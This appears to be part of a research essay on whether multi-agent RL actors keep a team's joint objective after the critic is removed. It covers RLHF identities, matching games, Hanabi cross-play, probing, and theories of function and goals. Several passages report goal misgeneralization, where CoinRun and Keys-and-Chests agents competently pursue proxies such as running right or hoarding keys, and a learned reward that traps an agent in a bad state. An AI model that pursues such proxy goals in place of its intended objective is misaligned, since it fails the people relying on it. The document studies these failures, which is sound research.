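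### How far the comparison with a team goes

The comparison holds on the main point, since in both cases deleting an evaluator that engineers use only in training leaves behaviour unchanged. The reward-recovery experiments also suggest that researchers could study teams by comparing the actors' behaviour before and after training and asking which reward would explain the change.

But a centralized critic usually has information that no single actor has, such as a partner's observations or the tiger's true position, whereas a language model's value network receives the same text as the policy. A team that loses its critic loses the only network that received all the agents' information at once, and discarding the value network after RLHF removes nothing comparable.

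The two cases also differ in where the reward comes from. In Dec-Tiger, a programmer writes the reward function, and J follows from it exactly. A reward model is an estimate of human judgement, so the goal of a trained language model could be either high scores from the reward model or answers that people prefer. These goals differ whenever the reward model is wrong, as it is about long-winded answers. Deleting the reward model does not change what people prefer.

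Human judgements also mix rewards with forecasts. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but expect them to keep her healthy. The usual way of training a reward model ignores the second possibility and treats her choice as a sign of immediate reward.

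Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward can equal the value function plus a constant. They assume that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the reward it has brought plus the value of the state in which it ends. The result holds with unlimited data if people compare single steps from the same starting state and the comparisons link all the states of the environment. What the developers call a reward model is then a critic, and its forecast of future reward is used to define success.

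In the researchers' example, an agent has to pass through an unpleasant state, where it receives −1 per step, to reach a large reward, and then has to wait a long time before it can try again. An agent trained on the learned reward stays in the unpleasant state forever, because people valued that state as a route to the large reward. Its average reward is −1, the worst possible. The proof covers only this small environment, though the researchers expect similar failures elsewhere. A reward model that scores complete answers to single questions is probably less prone to this mistake than one that scores fragments of a long task. Hand-written team rewards can contain the same mistake, for instance when designers add points for listening in Dec-Tiger.

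The largest difference is the number of policies. A language model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones, so after writing "cereal" it can make "milk" almost certain. In the breakfast game, neither agent sees what the other has chosen, so if both vary their choices independently, they will sometimes serve cereal with vodka. The optimal policy in the identity can have whatever distribution over whole answers the rewards determine, but separate actors can produce only some of those distributions, so the identity does not apply to a team without changes.

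## What the actors retain of the joint objective

The mathematics supports part of the argument that the actors retain the joint objective, but each actor retains something narrower. Engineers keep only the actors after training, and every update to the actors was meant to raise the team's return. This suggests that the joint goal passed into them during training and remains after the critic is gone. The best argument for this view comes from reward models. An ideally trained language model preserves the differences between the scores that a deleted reward model gave to its answers. If each actor did the same with the team's reward, deleting the critic would lose nothing important.

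### The identity for a team

Suppose two agents act once, at the same time, and share the reward r(a₁, a₂). As in RLHF, training raises the expected reward minus a penalty for drift, but now there are two actors, each with its own reference policy:

E[ r(a₁, a₂) ] − βD₁ − βD₂

Dᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between actor i and its reference ρᵢ. If agent 2's actor stays fixed, agent 1 faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which the reward for each of its actions is the team's reward averaged over what agent 2 does:

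Q₁(a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂) r(a₁, a₂)

A decentralized critic learns the same quantity, such as the value of 1.5 for cereal in the breakfast game. The single-agent identity therefore holds for agent 1 with Q₁ in place of the reward:

β ln[ π₁(a₁) / ρ₁(a₁) ] = Q₁(a₁) − β ln Z₁

Agent 2 has a matching equation that averages over agent 1. Training stops changing the actors, on average, only when both equations hold.

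Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, derive the corresponding result for tasks with many steps. Their actors are tables that hold one adjustable number, called a logit, for every action after every local history. Training adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly an actor spreads its probabilities. In a one-step game, this has the same effect as penalizing drift from a uniform reference. Wherever the average update is zero, each logit equals the action's value divided by the size of the bonus, minus an amount that depends only on the history. The value is the team's expected return, given what that one agent has seen and what it does next. (Their update ignores the effect of an action on later entropy bonuses. Otherwise the value would include those too.)

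This is good evidence that the actors retain some of the joint objective. No agent ever had a reward of its own, so the differences preserved in its probabilities are differences in the team's return. The result doesn't depend on a critic, so a team trained with REINFORCE would retain the same thing. But Q₁ is an average over agent 2's trained behaviour, so nobody could work out from Q₁ alone how much of it comes from the reward and how much from agent 2.

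### A matching game

A small game shows how much the averaging loses. Two agents each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice, and the team scores 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Both reference policies are uniform, and β is 0.25. The numbers below come from solving the equations, not from an experiment.

If both agents choose A with probability p, then A is worth p to each of them and B is worth 1 − p. The identity requires

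0.25 ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = p − (1 − p)

This equation has three solutions. Both agents can choose A with probability about 0.98, both can choose B with that probability, or both can choose A and B with equal probability. Training would not stay at the third solution, because once both agents lean slightly towards A, A becomes the better choice for each and they move further towards it.

A team that has settled on A matches about 96% of the time, so it does well by the joint objective. Each actor's log-ratio relative to its reference policy is about 0.96 higher for A than for B. The actor therefore encodes that A beats B by 0.96 points, but not that the aim is to match. An engineer who had only this actor and its reference policy could not tell whether the original game rewarded matching or simply rewarded choosing A.

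A single controller that picked both actions would retain more of the joint objective. With the same β and a uniform reference over the four joint actions, it would choose A twice 49% of the time, B twice 49% of the time, and each mismatch about 1% of the time. Its log-ratios would give the whole reward function up to a constant, with every match exactly one point better than every mismatch.

Combining the two separate actors' records doesn't recover it. The table adds them up, measured from a mismatch.

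| Joint action | Team's reward | Sum of the two actors' records |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 1 | 0.96 |
| One chooses A, the other B | 0 | 0 |
| Both choose B | 1 | −0.96 |

The sum is lowest when both actors choose B, although that earns the same reward as both choosing A. No other pair of records would always add up to the matching reward either. If f₁(a₁) + f₂(a₂) always equalled that reward, then f₁(A) + f₂(A) and f₁(B) + f₂(B) would both be 1, so all four numbers would add up to 2. But f₁(A) + f₂(B) and f₁(B) + f₂(A) would both be 0, so the same four numbers would also add up to 0.

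The loss matters in practice if someone pairs an actor from the team that settled on A with one from a team that settled on B. Both actors trained on the same reward function and come from teams that score 96%, but together they match about 4% of the time.

The actors may still have had the goal of matching. A British driver on her first morning in France may drift to the left side of the road even though her goal is to avoid other cars. She moves over when she meets oncoming traffic, which shows that only her habit was tied to her old partners. The actor in the matching game, by contrast, would keep choosing A for as long as the game lasted, because it has no memory of previous rounds and so can't respond to a mismatch.

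An actor with memory could do better. Suppose the agents play many rounds and can see each other's past choices. An actor could repeat its last choice after a match and choose at random after a mismatch. With a partner that always plays B, it would fail twice on average and then match in every round. It would do equally well with a partner that followed the same rule but started with B. Someone who watched this actor play with several partners would have good reason to say it was trying to match.

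But ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a rule. In the team that settled on A, a partner's B is nearly always a slip, and the best response to a slip is to keep choosing A. Training with one partner therefore rewards the actor for ignoring the evidence it would need with an unfamiliar partner. Its memory of partners' choices would become useful in this way only if it trained with partners that differed by more than occasional slips.

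### Retained action values

Agents trained with VDN or QMIX still choose actions by comparing action values when they run. The representational account of goals requires that a representation steer behaviour, and these values meet that requirement because deleting them would change what the agents do. They are the strongest candidates for an explicit goal that remains after training.

But VDN fits a sum of individual values to the team's reward, and no such sum can equal the matching game's reward for every joint action. If VDN learned from agents that choose at random, the best fit would be 0.5 for every joint action, and neither agent would have a reason to prefer A or B. If it learned from the team that settled on A, the best fit would give A an advantage of 0.96 for each agent, the same figure as in the log-ratios. Each agent would now store this number explicitly, but it would still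 measure the advantage of the agent's own action with its old partner.

QMIX can combine values in more complicated ways, but a rise in one agent's value can never lower the joint estimate. To represent the rewards in the matching game, agent 1 would have to assign A a higher value than B when agent 2 plays A, and a lower value than B when agent 2 plays B. It can't, because it computes its values without seeing agent 2's choice. The mixing network takes in the true state, but that doesn't help because the game has only one state.

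In independent Q-learning, each agent learns to estimate the team's return for each of its own actions. Unlike the individual values in VDN, these estimates are forecasts of a definite quantity. The agent still computes them at run time, and they affect what it does, so it is a counterexample to the weak conclusion of the critic argument. The estimates are decentralized, since each agent bases them only on its own history.

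### What the belief encoder keeps

In the language-model teams of Chen and colleagues, each agent keeps its belief encoder after training, and the critic's errors helped to train that encoder. The critic received only the encoders' summaries, so its accuracy depended on how much information they contained. The researchers prove that in an ideal case, where the summaries together contain everything relevant to the future return, a forecast based on them is as good as one based on all the agents' information. If training came close to this ideal, the running team would still have the information needed to forecast its return accurately, but it would be spread across several agents, and no component would combine it.

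The experiments measured performance and not the contents of the summaries, so it is unknown how close real training comes to this ideal. The performance gains were large on several tasks. In one, an agent could only inspect a simulated phone and its partner could only change it, so the inspecting agent had to pass on facts such as contact numbers. Teams with the encoder completed 77.5% of these tasks, compared with 59.2% for teams trained with an ordinary centralized critic. The rate was 64.5% when the encoder was trained to predict only the partner's actions, and 70.4% when it was trained to predict only facts about the task. The test sets were small, with 15 phone tasks and only three maps for the bridge-building game, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

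The gains suggest that the running agents use information about the task and each other that they would otherwise have missed. This information is useful for pursuing a joint goal, but information about a partner isn't a goal. For example, a burglar may record when the neighbours are at home without sharing any of their goals.

Many simpler agents also keep layers that a critic trained. In one of the designs that Forkel and colleagues tested, the actor and a decentralized critic share an input layer and two memory layers but have separate outputs. Deleting the critic's output leaves the shared layers unchanged. If that output was a single layer, it estimated the team's return by taking a weighted sum of the activity in the layer below it. An engineer who restored it could still get that estimate from the running agent, although the actor's choices may not depend on it.

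### Looking inside trained actors

Researchers can check what a network's memory contains by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on examples it hasn't seen, the activity contains that fact in a form that is easy to read.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used probes to study what an actor represents about its partner. They trained agents with memory to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup for a shared reward. The partners were fixed programs that differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and how quickly they could serve. The trained agent couldn't observe these speeds, but it had an extra action that assigned the partner one of the two jobs. Its only training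 signal was the reward.

At the start of an episode, probes predicted the partner's speeds from the agent's memory no better than chance. They became more accurate as the agent watched its partner work. This agent had trained with many partners and could assign them jobs. The researchers compared it with one that had trained with a single partner and one that had trained with just as many partners but couldn't assign them jobs. The probes were most accurate on the first agent and least accurate on the one that couldn't assign jobs.

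The agents also used what they had learned. Halfway through an episode in one test, the researchers replaced a partner that was quick with ingredients with one that was quick at serving. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved the new partner to the job it was better at. A version of the agent that could observe only its own square of the kitchen, its direction and what it was holding also coped with unfamiliar partners. It averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent with memory that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory.

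These agents are real examples of the actor imagined for the repeated matching game. Their weights are fixed, yet they adjust to a partner they have never met in ways that raise the team's reward. For Nagel, having a goal means pursuing an end flexibly and persistently, so on his view these agents can reasonably be said to have the goal of making soup together. Their flexibility comes from training with a variety of partners. That training used no centralized critic, since only one agent was learning.

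The experiment is weaker evidence that the actors contain the joint objective. The probes read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, which the agent would need to assign jobs well. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not probe for an estimate of how much soup the team would make. They also tested only one game, in which the agents' control over their partners made knowledge of the partners unusually valuable.

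Probing for plans would come closer to finding an aim than probing for partner speeds, because a plan connects an agent's present actions with a later outcome. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such probes for a single agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The researchers trained the probes on the agent's memory to predict facts that depend on its future behaviour, including its next actions, and did the same with versions of the agent saved at different points in training. Other research that Mon-Williams and colleagues review has found that agents trained to navigate remember the distance to a target, and that box-pushing agents show signs of planning. A network can thus learn to represent where it is heading without being designed to.

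Researchers could use the same technique to test the claim about teams directly, by recording an actor's memory while the team plays and training a probe to predict the team's later return from it. The probe's accuracy would be limited by what the actor has observed. In Dec-Tiger, an agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice doesn't know what its partner has heard, so even a perfect memory would only allow a forecast averaged over what the partner might have heard. An actor could therefore retain the equivalent of a decentralized critic, but not of a centralized one.

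A successful probe would also not show whether the estimate affects the actor's behaviour. To test this, researchers would have to alter the activity that the probe reads, so that the team appeared to be doing badly, and see whether the agent acted differently. If it did, the actor would contain an estimate of team success that influences what it does, and the weak conclusion would be false even for an actor that nobody had designed to compute values.

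### When the actor and the critic disagree

If training copied the critic's preferences into the actor, the two should favour the same things in unfamiliar situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found a case in which they did not. Their experiment tests the relation between an actor and its critic unusually directly. It used a single agent trained with PPO, so the critic saw the same images as the actor.

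The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues something other than its training objective.

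Next, they showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Although the coin was the game's only source of reward, the critic's estimates had come to depend on the end of the level instead.

To test whether the actor and the critic had learned the same mistaken goal, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The critic gave its highest values when the character stood at the wall. An actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it walked through and kept going right. The researchers conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the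 wall, and they call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

This is a problem for any simple version of the view that the goal passed from the critic into the actor. The critic's estimates shaped every update to the actor, but the actor still ended up with a different preference. The original argument about deletion also looks odd in this case. Deleting this critic would have removed a high estimate for standing beside walls, which the actor had never acted on, and the actor would have kept running right.

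Training never gave the actor a reason to stop at the wall. In the training levels, the wall was solid, and reaching the coin beside it ended the episode. The critic's high value there was a good prediction of the coming 10 points, and "move right" was a good rule for getting them. The actor and the critic began to disagree only in places that neither had encountered. The experiment therefore shows that they can generalize differently, but not that they were pursuing different things in training.

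The actor does appear to have been pursuing something, though. Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether a policy's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed pattern of behaviour. They tried it in a simple grid. One policy kept heading for the place where its target used to be, and the test gave a 0.9999 probability that it was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for another policy, which had memorized a route and failed when it started somewhere new. By this standard, a frozen policy can have a goal without a critic, and the goal can be the wrong one. The researchers add that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into their framework.

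A team could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the tiger in Dec-Tiger had always been behind the left door in training. The agents would learn to open the right door at once, without listening, and would score 20 every time. If the tiger were then behind a random door, the same agents would average −15. Each actor would have retained a preference for the right door, which had served the joint objective perfectly throughout training.

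More varied training reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it. What an actor retains of an objective therefore depends heavily on whether training separated the objective from the things that usually accompany it, which for a team include the behaviour of the other agents.

### Pairing agents from different training runs

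Cross-play tests whether actors depend on the partners they trained with. Researchers train several teams separately with the same algorithm, then form new teams from agents that have never played together. They compare the new teams' scores with those from self-play, in which agents keep their training partners. In the matching game, the cross-play score was 4% and the self-play score was 96%.

The card game Hanabi is the usual test. Two to five players try to lay out cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on a limited number of clues from the others. Skilled teams develop conventions, so a clue about a card's colour might also mean that the player should play it immediately. These conventions help a great deal when all the players share them, but can be disastrous when some don't.

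Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi teams with independent PPO and measured both scores. They varied the entropy coefficient, which scales the bonus for spreading probability across actions and plays the role of β. In the table, the low setting is 0.01, and the high setting is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. After training, each agent always took its most probable action.

| Players | Self-play, low setting | Cross-play, low setting | Self-play, high setting | Cross-play, high setting |
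|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

At the low setting, four-player teams score nearly 25 points with their own partners and almost nothing with strangers. If the actors retained a general goal of scoring well at Hanabi, they could not act on it with new partners. The driver's defence has some merit here too, because a game of Hanabi is short and a team loses after three wrong plays, so even a flexible player might not have time to adapt. But these results are at least consistent with the matching game, in which each actor retains the value of its actions with particular partners.

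At the high setting, the gap almost disappears for two players. Their cross-play score of 24.45 is slightly higher than the 24.30 that the researchers report for the best earlier methods, which were designed for playing with strangers. Both settings use the same learning algorithm, and in both the critics are decentralized and play no part in choosing actions. Losing the critic therefore can't explain why one group of agents fails with strangers while the other succeeds.

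Forkel and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. If the entropy coefficient is high enough, idealized training of tabular actors produces the same team from any starting point. That team treats symmetrical options alike, so it can't adopt an arbitrary convention such as "red means play". In the matching game, the threshold is a β of 0.5. Above it, the only solution is for both agents to choose at random, so all actors are perfectly compatible and score one half.

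A better outcome is possible if the game offers a safe option. In one of the researchers' examples, two agents score 2 if both choose their first action or both choose their second, and −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. Any combination that includes a third action scores 1. Teams trained with a low entropy coefficient settle on the first or second action, which scores 2 in self-play but averages 0 when agents from many different teams are paired. Above a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, every team settles on the third action and scores 1 with any partner.

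Training with a high entropy coefficient doesn't always find the best strategy that works with strangers. In another game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which it is. A right answer scores 10 and a wrong one −10. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal, or lose 3 points to show Bob the animal. Either player can also quit and score 1. Two teams with opposite light codes would each score 10 on their own but −10 when mixed, whereas showing the animal scores 7 with any sensible partner. With a high enough coefficient, the agents learned to show it. But when the penalty for showing the animal rose to 8, agents trained above the threshold quit for 1 point, even though showing it would still have scored 2. Alice could no longer rely on Bob to answer correctly often enough to make up for the penalty.

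The theorem suggests that the high setting succeeds in Hanabi because all the training runs produce nearly the same partners, rather than because the actors have retained the joint objective. An actor's values are still averages over its partners' trained behaviour, but a stranger now behaves like an old teammate. The researchers found that agents trained with different coefficients worked well together only when the coefficients were both high and close to each other, as one would expect if compatibility came from similar training rather than from a general aim of cooperating with any partner.

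Memory also helps agents play with strangers. In two-player Hanabi, agents that could remember only their latest observation needed much higher coefficients to do so. Forkel and colleagues suggest that without a memory of past moves, these agents struggle to interpret a partner's clues and so have to rely on very specialized conventions.

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result by a different approach, without changing the entropy. Its agents used a small language model to process text descriptions of both the situation and the possible actions. They trained only by self-play, yet their two-player cross-play scores were about as high as their self-play scores. With three to five players, cross-play scores fell but stayed above 15 points. The researchers think text helps because situations that differ only in colour have nearly identical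 descriptions, so what an agent learns about red cards carries over to blue ones. Text alone wasn't enough, since agents that read the same descriptions but chose from a fixed list of actions did worse with partners they hadn't trained with.

These agents keep their value networks, which estimate the team's return, when they play. Keeping such an estimate is neither necessary nor sufficient for good cross-play. The older Q-learning agents in the same study also kept theirs and did badly with strangers, while the high-entropy PPO agents did very well without consulting a critic when they played.

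Sudhakar and colleagues also paired their agents with agents trained by other algorithms, which is a harder test because the partners need not resemble those seen in training. Their agents did better in these pairs than the older Q-learning agents, and did particularly well with agents trained by off-belief learning, a method intended to prevent private conventions. Agents trained on games with two to five players seemed to do better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on one size of game. These results are stronger evidence of a general ability to play Hanabi with others than high scores among near-identical agents.

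In the newest results, from another cooperative card game called Yokai, high entropy did not help, because by the time agents from different runs had become compatible, they could no longer learn to play effectively. Other-Play, another method, swaps equivalent options during training, as if one agent's red were its partner's blue, so that agents can't rely on arbitrary labels. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents trained this way would also work together if different programmers had written their training code. They created 22 versions of the code, which differed in details such as network design and learning rate, and kept the 11 that produced competent teams. Agents paired with partners from other runs of the same version scored an average of 4.89, and agents paired across versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin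 of error.

These methods help agents that fail with strangers to succeed by changing how they train or how they perceive the game, without putting a critic back into the running team. Even if a team trained with a centralized critic, deleting it afterward could not lower the team's cross-play score. Training with that critic could still affect the score, since the type of critic can affect which convention a team adopts. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train two sets of teams that differed only in the critic's inputs and compare how each set played with strangers.

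## The view that the goal belongs to the team's history or to the team as a whole

Looking for the joint objective inside the critic or the actors makes sense only if step 3 of the argument is true, meaning that a system with a goal must have a part that represents the goal and uses it to steer behaviour. Some philosophers deny this. Selected-effects theorists determine what a thing is for from its history. Followers of Daniel Dennett attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. On either view, a team could have a joint goal that neither the actors nor the critic ever represented.

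### What the actors' habits are for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a beating sound, but only pumping is its function. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that, roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because those hearts made a sound. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Neander defends a version for biology, in which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favored it.

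Wright's version counts some effects as functions when they aren't. In a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, retold in Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is still there because of its effect, but poisoning people isn't its function. Many theorists therefore also require a suitable process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback.

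On this approach, a thing can have a function it can't perform. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives the example of a diseased heart that can't pump but is still for pumping. She also accepts that if scattered molecules came together by chance as an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump well but have no function, because it would have no history.

In Dec-Tiger, training strengthened the agents' habit of listening because listening had led to higher joint return. On the selected-effects view, the habit's function is to raise joint return, because that effect explains why the agents have the habit. Deleting the critic doesn't change the training history, so the habit keeps that function.

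The original theory applied to things that reproduce or are copied, and neither happens to an actor's habits during training. Garson (2024) extends it to anything that lasts longer than its rivals in a population because of something it does. For example, if an infant learns to use a piercing cry because it brings her father more reliably than a quiet one, that habit has a function. The extension risks giving functions to rocks, since hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones. Garson replied that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting, which scattered rocks don't. Critics then pointed to rocks in a tumbler, which grind one another down, and Garson accepts that his theory needs revision.

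Competition doesn't set learning apart from erosion. An actor's habits compete, since listening can become more likely only if opening doors becomes less likely, but the rocks in the tumbler compete too. Butlin points to a better reason for treating learning differently, which is that learning procedures have functions that come from evolution or from their designers. Engineers designed the learning rule to produce actors that earn a high return, whereas nobody designed erosion to produce hard rocks.

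### What shaped a habit and what triggers it

In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

Suppose a Dec-Tiger agent hears the tiger on the left twice and opens the right-hand door. The two clues triggered the action. Training connected those clues with that door because the connection raised joint return, which makes training the structuring cause. The critic helped make the connection before the engineers deleted it, and the connection remains without the critic, just as a cursor keeps moving after its programmer has left the company.

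Step 3 rules out a goal that only shaped the system in the past. A defender of step 3 can accept Dretske's distinction and reply that structuring causes explain how the team came to behave as it does, but not what it is trying to do. A selected-effects theorist then has to show that some histories produce goals as well as functions.

### Butlin's account of goals

A heart has a function but no goals. Butlin argues that the same is true of the image-labeling network AlexNet, but that DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games, has a goal. AlexNet learned from correctly labeled examples, and its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next. DQN learned from the game score. Its moves changed what appeared on the screen, and it learned to make some moves because they gave access to points later. On Butlin's account, DQN has a goal because its learning process responded to how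 actions change later situations and promoted reward over whole episodes.

A system of this kind keeps its goal after learning stops, because its actions still result from that learning. Kenton and colleagues' definition implies that it does not keep the goal, since it requires an agent to be able to adapt. Butlin considers a similar requirement and finds it somewhat attractive, but he prefers to define agents by what caused their actions.

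The Dec-Tiger team could meet Butlin's condition, because listening lowers the team's immediate reward and can raise its total only by improving a later choice. The team doesn't need a critic to qualify, because Butlin also accepts methods that simply record the total reward following each action, much as REINFORCE does. But the one-step matching game, in which two agents score by choosing the same letter, resembles the bandit problems that he excludes. In those problems, a learner finds out which of several options gives the most reward, and its choices never affect what it faces next. A team trained only on the matching game would therefore have useful habits but no goal.

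It is less clear whose goal it would be. Butlin attributes goals to whole systems, because whole systems interact with their environments over time. The Dec-Tiger team fits, since its joint actions change the environment and the joint reward shaped its behaviour. Each actor also fits, if its partner counts as part of its environment. Butlin's examples are single systems, so they don't settle whether the goal would belong to the team or to each actor.

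Butlin's account also implies that if engineers trained a second team to imitate the first from recorded examples, it could behave identically and still have no goal, because its own training never responded to the consequences of its actions. Some readers will find this hard to accept, but Butlin accepts it. He adds that his account does not describe having a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed behaviour and habit. Defenders of step 3 can fairly say they were asking about something closer to those.

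### When function and behaviour come apart

In a maze game called Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had the reverse. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

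Training strengthened the habit of collecting keys because keys led to open chests, so opening chests is the habit's function. In the test, though, the agent mostly pursued keys, so someone who knew only the habit's function would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Similarly, a Hanabi actor's habits have the function of raising the team's score, even when they ruin that score in cross-play with an unfamiliar partner.

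A team's history can also give it more than one function. If bonus points teach the Dec-Tiger agents to listen forever, training has selected that habit because it earned points. But the designers built the training program to produce agents that open the safe door, and Millikan allows a product to inherit a function from the device that made it. The habit then has the function of earning points, which it performs perfectly, and the function of opening the safe door, which it never performs. Garson accepts such conflicts. For example, evolution may have given the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, while a person's own learning gives it the function of pursuing cocaine.

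### The comparison with evolution

Zebras have stripes partly because stripes deter biting flies, and zebras with fewer flies left more offspring. A zebra doesn't have to calculate how many offspring its stripes will bring. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made this point by describing organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness. Langosco and colleagues likewise note that people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible.

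Turner uses the same comparison to argue that selection for reward need not produce agents that want reward. A selected-effects theorist can agree and still say that the agents' habits exist for the sake of reward, just as stripes exist to deter flies.

Selection can also act on groups. If groups whose members share food outlast groups whose members don't, sharing can spread even though no member knows how well its group is doing. Garson cites David Sloan Wilson's work on water striders, insects in which selection among individuals may favour sexually aggressive males while selection among groups works against them.

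A shared reward removes this conflict. Training never gives an actor extra reward for doing better than its partner, so the actor's habits persist only because of what they contribute to the team. In this respect, cooperative training resembles group selection with no competition inside the group, but it usually adjusts a single team repeatedly instead of choosing among many.

Natural selection also works without an explicit critic. Zebras reproduce or fail to, but nothing forecasts how many offspring a striped zebra will have and adjusts its genes accordingly. This makes natural selection more like training from recorded rewards. If stripes can have a function without such a forecast, a critic can't be necessary for an actor's habits to have a function.

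Another difference is that natural selection continues, while training stops. This matters because the traditional theory counts only recent selection. If biting flies died out, deterring them would eventually stop being the function of zebra stripes. A frozen team doesn't gradually lose its functions in this way, because it is more like a single zebra than like the species. A zebra's stripes keep their function for its whole life, even in a zoo without flies. The team's functions could change if engineers kept selecting among versions after release, for example by withdrawing those that users disliked.

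### Treating the team as an agent

Dennett's intentional stance ignores a system's history. An observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate this with the policy network of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go well even without AlphaGo's search through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, but an observer can predict a good deal about its play by assuming that it wants to win.

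AlphaGo's policy network is in much the same position as an actor without its critic. Deleting the critic does not change how well a goal predicts the team's behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a test that compares how well two kinds of description predict a series of actions. A "device" description is a list of responses to inputs, such as turning right at a wall. An "agent" description consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes an optimal step towards it. With equal prior odds, the probability that the system is an agent is G / (G + D), where G and D are the probabilities of the observed actions under the agent and device descriptions.

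They tried the test on a triangle moving through a grid with coloured balloons. The probability that the triangle was an agent was about 0.999 when it went straight to the magenta balloon and close to zero when it ran in circles. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when only 36 were needed, still counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

As Langosco and colleagues remarked, teams do not fit this test naturally. Orseau and colleagues assume one clearly identified system with one stream of inputs and one of outputs. An observer could meet this assumption by treating a team as one system whose input is everything the agents observe and whose output is their joint action. But a single agent with all that information would behave differently from a team.

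In Dec-Tiger, two agents acting on separate clues sometimes open both doors, which one agent with all the clues would never do. An observer who treats the pair as one agent has to count all those episodes as mistakes. Treating them as two agents who want the same thing but have heard different clues is more accurate. This still attributes a shared goal to them, though working out what they should do is much harder than planning for one agent.

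### Scoring a whole team

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a probability. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision among n options, made after observing s, their model of a system pursuing the utility U is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

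Here d is the chosen option, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the system chooses well. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best option. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

MEG = max over β of E[ ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) ]

where E is the average over what the real system does. In the researchers' example, a mouse goes left or right and heads towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also heads towards it 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

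The definition applies to any set of decisions, so it can cover all of a team's actions. But the researchers' algorithms only cover problems in which every decision depends on the full current state, which a team's members normally can't see. The matching game is small enough to work out by hand. In the team that settled on A, each actor chooses it about 98% of the time.

| How the observer treats the team | Goal | Score |
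|---|---|---|
| One controller choosing both actions | Match | 0.52 |
| Two actors choosing separately | Match | 1.18 |
| Two actors choosing separately | Choose A as often as possible | 1.18 |

The maximum score for two choices between two options is 1.39. Treating the pair as one controller scores lower because a controller whose only goal is to match has no reason to prefer two As to two Bs, so the model predicts them equally often. Two separate actors can match reliably only if both favour the same letter. The definition allows either a pair that favours A or a pair that favours B, and uses whichever fits the behaviour better. Part of the separate actors' higher score therefore comes from choosing the convention after seeing the behaviour.

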